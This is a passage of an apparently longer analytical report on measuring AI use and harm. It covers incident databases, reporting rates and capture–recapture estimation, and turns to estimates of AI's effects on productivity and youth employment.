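The direction of the misses matters as much as their size. If the index were sound and the misses independent, six in a row would fall on the same side about one time in 32. Six misses take a year and a half with a quarterly survey, and the index could be badly wrong during that time. They take 12 weeks with a survey every two weeks, which is a good reason to add a question about frequency of use to the Census survey.

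Meanwhile, past misses can set the width of the published range. *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (2026) provides a method that needs only past aggregate estimates, and widens an interval only when there are signs that it is too narrow. A rough version of the idea is

variance of the drift = average squared miss − variance from the survey's sampling error

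If the last four misses were 3, −1, 4 and −2 percentage points, the average squared miss is 7.5. With a survey standard error of 1 point, the drift has a variance of 6.5, or a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The index should then be reported with a margin of about 5 points either way, even if it is based on trillions of tokens. Four misses are very few to estimate drift from, and the margin holds only if future shifts resemble past ones. That condition failed for Flu Trends, which had been fitted only to ordinary winters when the 2009 pandemic arrived.

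## Incident counts, reporting rates and missing denominators

The publishers of an index of AI use could check it against a survey every few months, but people who count AI harms rarely have a survey to check against. The two main public incident databases both depend on what journalists cover.

### Collecting incidents from the news

Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), it had received 5,866 submissions by 2026, 84 percent of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors pass on articles they come across about AI going wrong, though some search with keyword alerts. Editors check that each article alleges a harm or near-harm involving an AI system, and group all reports of the same event into one incident. By 2026, the database contained 1,460 incidents.

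The OECD uses software to find AI incidents and hazards in news articles. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service sorts more than 150,000 articles a day into clusters about the same event, and language models classify the roughly 1,000 clusters a day that concern AI. An event is an incident if AI led to harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly have done so. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor.

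That is six times as many incidents as the volunteers' database contains, partly because the software counts some events more than once. It adds new articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit filed a year later is likely to become a separate incident. It also includes general articles about a problem. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm in 2024 and 2025, they found 85 matches, of which four remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

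*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merges both databases with a third, excludes OECD entries without actual harm, and counts 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 appear only in the OECD monitor. Where the records gave both dates, the database date came a median of 117 days after the harm began, and a quarter of the delays were longer than 485 days. The data for the latest months will therefore show fewer incidents than occurred, as in the reporting triangle.

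Most AI harms never reach an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and pass it to someone who publishes it. Then a database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If 60 percent of cases got through each filter, fewer than 5 percent would get through all six. A case of an American chatbot saying something shocking gets through easily, but a case of a credit-scoring model penalising certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably doesn't.

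### How a rising count can hide a falling rate

Database entries equal amount of use × harm per use × reporting rate. Here is what can happen to the three factors over two years, with invented numbers:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 400 million | × 4 |
| Harms per million conversations | 20 | 10 | × 0.5 |
| Harms | 2,000 | 4,000 | × 2 |
| Reporting rate | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
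| Database entries | 40 | 120 | × 3 |

The number of entries tripled even though harm per conversation fell by half. Dividing by the number of conversations corrects only part of the error, because entries per million conversations fell by only 25 percent, from 0.4 to 0.3. If the reporting rate had fallen from 2 to 1 percent instead of rising, the database would have had 40 entries in both years while the number of harms doubled.

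Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, compared incidents with use without estimating a reporting rate. (Trout works for a company that insures AI systems.) Their incident index averages the growth in AI Incident Database entries, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures about matters such as banned accounts and abusive content. Their use index averages the growth in users, messages, tokens and business spending on AI models. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the use index 19.3-fold, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by 80 percent. When they left out any one source, the ratio fell by between 69 and 89 percent.

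This doesn't show that AI became 80 percent safer per use. If the share of harms that reached these sources had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, harm per use would not have changed. A fall that large may be unlikely, but the team suspects that newspapers increasingly ignore individual incidents as AI becomes routine. The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller decline. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about an eighth. That comparison has the opposite problem, because a company that invests in detection will find more violations even if users behave no worse.

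### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues estimate use and harm separately. They first write a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what creates the opportunity for harm, what counts as a harm, and the period covered. They then estimate both quantities for two periods and compare the trends. If use rises and harm per use falls, they call the result "Mitigating". If both rise, they call it "Escalating". An analyst who can't estimate a quantity to within a factor of 100 is supposed to give no answer.

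In their main example, they estimate the number of conversations in which American users came to AI systems for support and the systems encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They divided ChatGPT's weekly users by its share of traffic to the main AI platforms, to include rival products, and took the roughly 18 percent who live in the United States. This gave 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and they applied that share to every chatbot.

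To estimate harm, they multiplied the number of these conversations by the share in which the chatbot responded badly. They based that share on OpenAI's published comparisons of how its models handle difficult conversations of this kind, which they read as showing 60 percent bad responses until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent after that.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
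| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

Estimated harm per conversation fell by about 45 percent, so the trend was classified as Mitigating, although the number of bad responses rose by 1.6 million.

The user numbers are almost certainly too high. The figure of 243 million is more than two-thirds of the US population, including children, and the method counts people twice if they use both ChatGPT and Gemini. But this error doesn't affect the last row of the table, because the team calculated harm by multiplying the same conversation count by a percentage. The decline in harm per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's figures about its own models.

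The result depends on whether OpenAI's figures also apply to other chatbots. ChatGPT had roughly two-thirds of the traffic in 2025. If the other chatbots had continued to respond badly 60 percent of the time, the overall share of bad responses would have been 42 percent instead of 33, a fall of about 30 percent instead of 45. The 60 percent for 2024 is also partly a guess, since OpenAI published no comparable figures for models older than GPT-4o.

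The team gives Mitigating a probability of 59 percent, Escalating 10 percent, and no clear classification 32 percent. To get these numbers, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each use estimate by a factor of 1.5, and drew the errors independently. But in this example harm and use share most of their errors, and the shared errors cancel in the ratio of the two. The relevant uncertainty is in the share of bad responses, and nobody has estimated it.

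The incident databases contributed almost nothing to the estimate by Mengesha and colleagues. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. When a language model estimated how many harms those entries described, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, mostly because one entry was about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and another was about chatbot characters designed to promote harm. Mengesha and colleagues note that the databases point in the same direction as their estimate, but this is weak support because they probably used the same OpenAI statement to make the estimate.

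The framework was also applied to three kinds of deliberate misuse. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams could not be classified, because attackers don't disclose how often they use AI and nobody reports the attempts that fail. Voice-clone fraud could be classified only by counting the people who might be targeted, because there is no figure for how many were. One of the framework's better features is that it allows a risk to be left unclassified.

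Where reliable figures are missing, the framework compares trends instead, on the assumption that a steady bias will cancel out. The Dutch whooping cough study relied on the same assumption when it held the reporting rate constant. It would be a bad assumption for news reports about chatbots and suicide, because wrongful-death lawsuits brought the subject a lot of press attention during the period in question.

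### Self-driving cars, where somebody counts the miles

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on its roads to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these records to test what can be learned from the news-based count alone. Their paper shares three authors with Mengesha's, so the two should not count as independent endorsements of the epidemiological approach.

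The aim was to assign each kind of AI harm to one of six phases, like those health officials use to describe an epidemic. The phases start with no evidence of cases and include "Rapid Expansion", "Endemic and Unmitigated" (a persistently high level) and "Rare and Mitigated". The procedure corrects incident counts for late entries, divides them by the amount of use, and then removes the effect of press attention, measured by Google searches. The last step uses statistical methods to look for points where the remaining series shifts to a new level.

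Incident counts need a substantial correction for reporting delays. For the 75 vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, the fitted delays imply that half of all reports arrive within about 17 days, but a tenth take more than 15 months. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay is one day, so vehicle and deepfake incidents need separate corrections.

From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded at most four vehicle incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, and shifting one of them by up to six months never produced a statistically significant match. When the team assigned phases to each series separately, the two agreed in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement,

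agreement beyond chance = (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.06

The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but the dates span only 74, so its percentages may not be exact. The state's series changed level five times and the news series three times, and only two of those changes coincided.

The number of incidents stayed flat between December 2020 and November 2024, and incidents per million miles fell slightly. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incident count reflects more driving rather than more dangerous driving. The data are consistent with that, but the fall has a p-value of 0.27, so they are also consistent with no change in harm per mile. The incidents appear to come from news reports, so a decline in press coverage would lower the rate just as safer cars would. Dividing the state's own collision count by the miles driven would avoid that problem.

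Abraham and colleagues concluded that no statistical procedure could assign phases from the news data alone and that a panel of experts should do it, with the data as one input. As a demonstration, they read the incident reports without using the state's figures and picked out Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. Two of these matched important shifts in the state's data, which is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the history of the industry. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that total harm follows total miles, but whether cars are becoming more dangerous is what an incident rate is supposed to measure.

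### When the denominator is a guess

Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven, so Abraham and colleagues used as a proxy the number of people who had starred, or bookmarked, eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving the weight of each star every two years. After adjusting for this and for Google searches, they found that the level of incidents, based on 296 cases, was low for five years and then persistently higher from March 2022 onwards. The result held when they varied the two-year period and several other settings.

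None of those checks tests whether stars track the use of deepfakes. Stars come mainly from people interested in code, and buying a cloned voice from a commercial website adds no stars on GitHub. If real use had grown tenfold while the star index grew threefold, the model would show each use becoming more than three times as harmful, even if the actual harm per use had not changed. The team accepts that its deepfake phases describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per use.

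The final label also involved judgement. The team's six-phase rules put the period since 2022 in the "Endemic Mitigated" phase, but the team changed it to "Endemic Unmitigated" because nobody had shown that an intervention reduced the risk in a lasting way.

Such labels spread quickly. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database's blog said deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model", and four days later The Guardian reported that a study had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues present this as a warning, since the "study" was an informal blog post. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) lists the same Guardian article among the database's achievements. McGregor founded the database and also co-wrote the paper by Abraham and colleagues.

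Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that vehicles are the one field of AI where the problem largely doesn't exist. (He advises the project that produced both papers.) In recruitment, nearly every large American company uses software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many individual decisions AI shapes. In health care, there are at least three ways to count use, and they give different rates for the same harm. With invented numbers for a hospital where AI contributed to 20 injuries in a year:

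| Unit of use | Number in a year | Injuries per million |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of an AI system | 2 million | 10 |
| Decisions in which a clinician responded to AI advice | 40,000 | 500 |
| Patient encounters with any AI system running | 10,000 | 2,000 |

If the hospital doubled the number of automatic risk scores that nobody reads, the first rate would halve, though no patient would be safer. Decisions are probably the best unit because that is where AI affects care, but Santoro notes that most electronic health records don't mark them. Even with a good rate, showing that AI caused the injuries would require a comparison with similar patients whose clinicians had no AI advice. For chatbots, usage logs could supply the denominator if providers published totals by country and topic.

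### Estimating what both lists missed

Epidemiologists have a way to estimate a reporting rate without a complete register. Capture–recapture began as a way to count wild animals. Biologists tag some fish, put them back, and see how many fish in the next catch have tags. With lists of events, the share of list B that also appears on list A is an estimate of the share of all events that A caught:

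overlap ÷ B = A ÷ N, so N = A × B ÷ overlap

where A and B are the numbers of events on each list and N is the total number of events. If one list has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 60 are on both, the estimate is 300 × 200 ÷ 60 = 1,000. The first list caught 30 percent of them.

The epidemiologists Ernest Hook and Ronald Regal reviewed the method's conditions and limits in 1995. The news-based databases have trouble with all the main conditions:

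| Condition | AI incident databases |
|---|---|
| Every entry is a real case from the same period and place | The OECD monitor includes general articles, and many entries lack the date of the harm |
| The set of cases doesn't change while the lists form | An analyst can choose a past year, but late entries continue to arrive |
| Analysts can tell which entries are the same case | The OECD monitor splits some events into several entries |
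| Being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other | Both lists draw largely on the same news |
| Every case has the same chance of getting on a list | A viral chatbot scandal has a much better chance than a biased credit score |

Unequal chances do the most damage here. Imagine that AI causes 20,000 incidents in a year, but only 4,000 are the sort of thing a newspaper would print. Two databases each catch half of those 4,000, entirely independently of each other. Each has 2,000 incidents, and 1,000 are on both lists, so

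N = 2,000 × 2,000 ÷ 1,000 = 4,000

The estimate is a fifth of the true number. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 3,900 to 4,100 because it accounts only for chance in which newsworthy incidents each database caught. An analyst would conclude that each database has a reporting rate of 50 percent, when the real rate is 10 percent. Dividing the incidents into groups by country or type of harm helps if some groups have a lower chance of coverage, but it can't estimate the size of a group that has no chance of coverage.

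Other violations can raise or lower the estimate. If the editors of one database also read the other, the overlap might rise to 1,500 and the estimate would drop to about 2,700. If the analyst missed half of the matches, the overlap would be 500 and the estimate 8,000. Errors can cancel, so a plausible total does not prove that the conditions hold.

With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them, but they still have to assume something about the cases that no list caught. These assumptions can be contentious, as they were for the number of modern slavery victims in Britain. In 2014 Bernard Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, used the overlaps between official and charity lists of 2,744 potential victims to estimate that there had been 10,000 to 13,000 victims in 2013. Politicians and campaigners quoted the figure widely, but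 Whitehead, Jackson, Balch and Francis later argued that the method was unreliable for this purpose because the data were unlikely to meet its assumptions. For example, police and charities refer victims to each other, which creates overlap, and a victim whom nobody ever meets can't appear on any list. Both problems make the estimate too low, but others, such as missed matches, make it too high, and the lists alone aren't enough to tell which effect is larger.

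*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) extends the method by dividing incidents into groups and estimating how many incidents in each group went unreported and how many people died in them. This would suit AI, because a missed incident can affect one person or a million.

No published study appears to have applied capture–recapture to AI incidents. The closest work in AI, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), estimates how many AI agent actions are missing from several incomplete logs. In simulations where records disappeared at random, 95 percent intervals contained the true number about 95 percent of the time. When losses were a fifth higher for the actions that one of the logs couldn't record, the intervals contained it only 19 percent of the time. These intervals were barely wider than before,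 and nothing in the output would have alerted an analyst to the failure.

Allmendinger and colleagues have already done much of the laborious work of deciding which entries in three incident databases describe the same event. Capture–recapture with their matches would estimate only the number of newsworthy incidents, but it could still be worth doing every year. If the share of newsworthy incidents that the databases recorded rose from 40 to 60 percent, analysts would know that better collection alone had increased the number of entries by half.

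### What mandatory reports add

A legal duty to report could reach cases that never make the news. By December 2026, the duties specific to AI covered little and gave the public almost nothing to count:

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents, to national authorities | No requirement |
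| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | No requirement |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of leading AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | No requirement |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A handful of leading AI developers | Much the same as in California | No requirement |
| California's vehicle-testing rules | Companies that test autonomous vehicles | Every collision, and miles driven | Yes |

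Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026. They add that the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious, and that nobody is responsible for combining the reports sent to different authorities. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define kinds of incident and create a route to federal reporting, beginning with voluntary reports.

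Securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about important risks, but their filings mention few AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported 33 of them, or 1.7 percent. These rules don't cover most incidents, because 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the US regulator.

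Companies have good reason not to report harms. McGregor points out that a frank written account of a harm would help a plaintiff's lawyer, and that product-liability suits against technology companies are increasing. He advises governments to start with security incidents, since companies are already used to sharing information about software vulnerabilities. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and discusses choices such as whether to collect near misses and how to combine mandatory and voluntary reports.

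Publishing regulators' reports, even without company names, would help estimation most by letting analysts measure the reporting rate. Suppose a regulator received 200 reports of serious incidents in a year, and 30 of them also appeared in the AI Incident Database. If companies had reported every serious incident, the database's reporting rate for incidents of that kind would be 15 percent, and the calculation would not have to assume that the two lists were independent. Analysts could then track the rate from year to year, whereas comparisons of trends now have to assume it is constant. The rate would be too high for milder harms, which interest journalists less, and would not apply to people who misuse AI in secret. The California collision reports already allow this calculation for self-driving cars. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly totals, and the next step would be to match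 the individual crashes.

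## From AI use to jobs and productivity

Usage logs and surveys show what people do with AI, but no data source records whether output rose or jobs disappeared because of it. A payroll file lists the people a firm employs, but not the graduate it would have hired if it had not bought AI software. Economists have to estimate what would have happened without AI, and their estimates differ by far more than their published margins of error.

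### Multiplying up from tasks

One approach starts with individual tasks:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI affects × adoption × time saved × labour share

The labour share is the part of total costs that goes to workers. The formula includes it because saving workers' time reduces labour costs but not other costs, such as rent. The formula applies Hulten's theorem, which states that when one activity becomes cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by the percentage saving times that activity's share of the economy. If contract drafting makes up 1 percent of GDP and becomes 20 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.2 percent.

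Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, filled in the factors in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024):

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

"The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (Acemoglu, 2024) estimates that AI could affect tasks making up 19.9 percent of the economy, and expects firms to find AI profitable for 23 percent of those within ten years. In the paper's estimates, AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of these tasks, and labour is 53.5 percent of their total cost. Multiplying the four figures gives a total factor productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percent a year.

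Anthropic (2026) uses the same theorem to estimate a gain of 1.8 percentage points a year. Its economists had Claude estimate how long each task in a sample of conversations would take a person alone, and how long it took with AI. They took the logarithm of each speed-up, weighted it by the task's share of wages, and spread the total over ten years. The annual figure implies a total of about 0.18.

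Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together, while Anthropic's is for output per hour worked. If firms add capital as they become more productive, as Anthropic assumes, dividing Acemoglu's figure by the labour share converts it to output per hour. It becomes 1.2 percent over ten years, or 0.12 percentage points a year, so Anthropic's is 15 times as high.

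To see where the gap comes from, one can reduce each estimate to two numbers. In Anthropic's data, requests that take a high-school education to understand get a ninefold speed-up, which is 2.2 in logarithms. A total of 0.18 is what one would get if AI sped up 8.2 percent of paid work ninefold. Acemoglu's version has 4.6 percent of work (0.199 × 0.23) with a saving of 0.27. Swapping the numbers gives these gains in output per hour:

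| | 4.6% of work affected (Acemoglu) | 8.2% of work affected (implied by Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Saving of 0.27 (Acemoglu) | 0.12 points a year | 0.22 points a year |
| Saving of 2.2 (Anthropic) | 1.0 points a year | 1.8 points a year |

The time saved changes the answer eightfold, and the share of work affected less than twofold.

Neither estimate of time saved is reliable. Acemoglu's 27 percent is the average from two experiments, on professional writing and customer support. Both used early chatbots, so the figure is probably too low for current models. Anthropic's speed-ups are model estimates rather than timed measurements. Users also choose which tasks to bring to Claude, presumably those where they expect it to help most.

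Using logarithms also affects the estimate. A ninefold speed-up saves 89 percent of the time spent on a task but counts as 2.2, the natural logarithm of nine. That is right if people respond by doing much more of the faster task. If they do only as much of it as before, AI frees 7.3 percent of working time over the decade, equivalent to about 0.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year.

### How one estimate becomes six

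Anthropic's economists varied some of these assumptions themselves. They multiplied each time saving by how often Claude succeeded at the task, as judged by Claude. They also varied the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily workers can shift their time to tasks that AI speeds up. A teacher who plans lessons faster can't replace classroom hours with more lesson plans, so the elasticity for teaching is low.

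| Version | Points of productivity growth a year |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 1.8 |
| Adjusted for success, business traffic | 1.0 |
| Adjusted for success, consumer chats | 1.2 |
| Tasks hard to substitute (elasticity 0.5) | 0.7–0.9 |
| Tasks hard to substitute, adjusted for success | 0.6–0.8 |
| Tasks easy to substitute (elasticity 1.5) | 2.2–2.6 |
| Original method, but counting very rare tasks | About 5 |

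The last row is the most worrying. Anthropic counted a task as affected if it appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. Lowering the cut-off to 15 raises the estimate from 1.8 to about 5 points, because many more tasks qualify. Anthropic's economists explain in a footnote that they chose 200 because it reproduces their estimate from an earlier sample of 100,000 conversations, so the larger sample can't confirm that estimate.

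None of these versions of the calculation accounts for adoption. Once a task clears the cut-off, each one applies the time saving to everyone who does that task at work. The share of tasks is also hard to measure. Anthropic reports that AI is now used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 percent of jobs, up from 36 percent, but the new figure pools all its releases, which can only add tasks. The share of working time that those tasks take up matters more than their number. Claude covers only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but one of them takes up most of their day. It covers half of a microbiologist's tasks, but not the laboratory work that takes the longest.

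Errors in a chain like this multiply. Suppose each of the four factors could be 1.5 times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25. If they are all in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5. In estimates from usage logs, the errors probably are in the same direction, because keen users apply AI to more kinds of task and get more out of each.

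Surveys of firms offer a rough check on the whole chain. Genre and Parpais (2026) report a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms with at least 20 employees, taken between February and April 2026. Two-thirds used generative AI, and 31 percent of those users, or about a fifth of all firms surveyed, reported productivity gains so far. The firms expected larger gains within three years, along with a moderately negative effect on employment. Managers' impressions are a crude measure, but they suggest that an estimate that assumes a productivity gain for every adopter describes a possible future better than the present.

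### What national totals can rule out

The opposite approach starts from the measured total and asks how much of it AI could account for:

AI's contribution = measured growth − growth there would have been without AI

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that output per hour grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of about 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. If productivity would otherwise have grown 1.5 percent, AI and everything else that changed since 2019 added 0.6 percentage points. If growth would have slowed to 1 percent, they added 1.1 points, and if it would have reached 2.1 percent anyway, they added nothing. Growth can easily change by more than 0.6 points from one year to the next, and the bureau keeps revising its figures for years after publishing them.

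Total productivity growth can still help rule out large effects today. If AI were already adding 5 points a year, productivity in the rest of the economy would have to be falling by about 3 percent a year. An effect of 1.8 points would leave only 0.3 for everything else, which is possible but unlikely. Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points could still be right, because it is an average for the coming decade and most of the gain could arrive late. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.12 points is too small to ever confirm or reject using national statistics.

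Building data centres also raises GDP, because it counts as investment whether or not AI makes its users more productive. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, although they made up only 4 percent of GDP. The 92 percent overstates AI's contribution, partly because the category includes ordinary laptops and office software. Much of the equipment is also imported, and the figure doesn't subtract imports as statisticians do when they calculate GDP.

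Neither this share nor Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP figure shows whether a law firm that pays for a chatbot gets more done.

### What the payroll records show

Employment totals can hide an effect too. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in the ADP payroll records that feed Stanford's dashboard. It sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure score, based mostly on GPT-4's ratings of each occupation's tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment grew by 6 percent overall and by 4 percent in the most exposed group, so these totals show no sign of mass job losses.

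The picture is different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10 percent in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19 percent

The shortfall was 15 percent in data up to July 2025, so it has kept growing. Older workers show no comparable gap. Young workers are less than a tenth of the sample, and losses in the exposed occupations took about 6 points off their employment, so the effect on total employment is below 0.6 percent, too small to show up in a national jobs report.

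The 19 percent measures the fall in exposed employment relative to less exposed employment, not the share of jobs that young people lost. More than a third of the 21-point difference comes from growth in the less exposed comparison group. If a graduate who can't find work as a programmer becomes a care assistant, that person counts twice in the gap, once as a loss in exposed employment and once as a gain in less exposed employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that growth in the less exposed groups offset most of the exposed groups' losses, and total employment in this age band fell by only 2 percent.

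The change came from hiring. Separations, meaning people leaving or losing their jobs, fell everywhere, and by at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others. A wave of AI layoffs would have raised separations in the exposed occupations relative to the others. Base pay hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

### Interest rates, remote work and education

Hiring might have slowed in these occupations anyway. American interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, remote work may make juniors harder to train, and pandemic schooling may have left graduates less prepared. The team compared the most and least exposed groups again, each time allowing for one of these. For workers aged 22 to 25, at firms in the data since 2018, the results were:

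| Adjusted for | Employment in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates don't seem to explain the link between AI exposure and hiring, but the test may miss how higher rates affected software companies. Its scores for sensitivity to interest rates come from before 2020 and mainly capture industries that produce goods, such as construction. The evidence on remote work conflicts. Lambert and Schindler, using online career profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the link. The Stanford team applied their method to payroll data and found that the link remained.

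The adjustment for education is the hardest to settle. It halves the estimate, and with all three adjustments the result is no longer statistically significant. If something other than AI hurt graduate jobs, the smaller estimate is right. But AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. The team treats the two estimates as a range, and payroll data can't narrow it.

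Exposed occupations were also on an unusual path before ChatGPT. During the pandemic they gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations, and they have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022, and the other 17 took them below their 2018–2019 level. A correction after overhiring should have stopped at that level. This is the paper's best argument that the fall wasn't simply a correction after the pandemic, though it doesn't show that AI was the cause.

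Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in ADP's payroll data but 2.2 points (interval −1.1 to +5.5) in the American Community Survey, a government survey. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services (23.1 and 21.3 points). In education, health and public administration, the payroll gap is 7.4 points, but exposed jobs grew 24.5 points faster in the survey. Changes to the survey's weights explain some of the disagreement. ADP's clients are larger than average and include more exposed occupations, so the 19 percent figure shouldn't be treated as a national estimate.

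Results also depend on which outcome is measured. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, used Anthropic's logs to score 321 occupations' exposure to AI and compared them from 2015 to 2025. Real wage growth in the exposed occupations fell by 6.7 percent, with no detectable change in employment, almost the reverse of the Stanford pattern. The two employment results can both be right, because the Apollo paper pooled workers of all ages. Its wage result is less convincing. The effect is strongest among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter, and absent among top earners, who use AI most. Low-wage workers got unusually large raises after the pandemic, and the end of that boom would produce much the same pattern. Scores from usage logs are also biased by who uses the product.

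### France and Canada

In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that since late 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist the work than in other occupations. Contract terminations have also fallen, and firms that use AI intensively don't differ significantly from others in total employment. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the shortfall for people aged 21 to 29 is 75,000 permanent contracts a year.

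Rahmoune (2026), in *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes*, reported the French result under a headline that AI had destroyed 75,000 permanent contracts a year. That treats each missing hire as a destroyed job, but the effect on employment also depends on departures. If 75,000 fewer people start a permanent job and 60,000 fewer leave one, employment is 15,000 lower than it would have been. Remote work also makes the French result harder to interpret, because the jobs people can do from home are the easiest to automate, according to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026).

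Statistics Canada (2026) found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the job market was weak for beginners in general. The studies could all be right about their own countries. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that research can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, and notes that some firms blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway.

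### Counting what is missing

Some estimates skip the comparison between occupations and compare the present with a projection of the past. Epidemiologists do this with deaths:

excess deaths = deaths observed − deaths expected from earlier years

The method was valuable during the COVID-19 pandemic because it included victims who had never been tested. It also included people who died because hospitals were full, and it can't separate the two groups.

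An estimate of excess deaths depends on how many deaths were expected. In 2022 the World Health Organization estimated that Germany had 195,000 excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. It had mistaken a dip in deaths in 2019 for a trend and projected further declines, so its expected number was too low. The corrected estimate was about 122,000, although the count of actual deaths had hardly changed.

The Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and the organisation RAISE US applied the same logic to American office work. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that there are about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with 33.4 million if growth had continued on its path from 2005 to 2019. The difference is the 1.5 million "missing" jobs. Employment has also fallen by 700,000 since April 2023, so it stood at about 32.6 million then. Other baselines give other answers:

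| Baseline | Jobs expected now | Jobs missing |
|---|---|---|
| The 2005–19 path continues | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| Employment stays at its April 2023 level | 32.6 million | 0.7 million |
| From 2020, growth is 0.5 points a year below the old path | 32.3 million | 0.4 million |
| From 2020, growth is 0.7 points a year below the old path | 31.9 million | About none |

A slowdown of 0.7 points a year is plausible in an ageing country. None of these baselines is obviously right, so a range of zero to 1.5 million is fairer than either figure alone.

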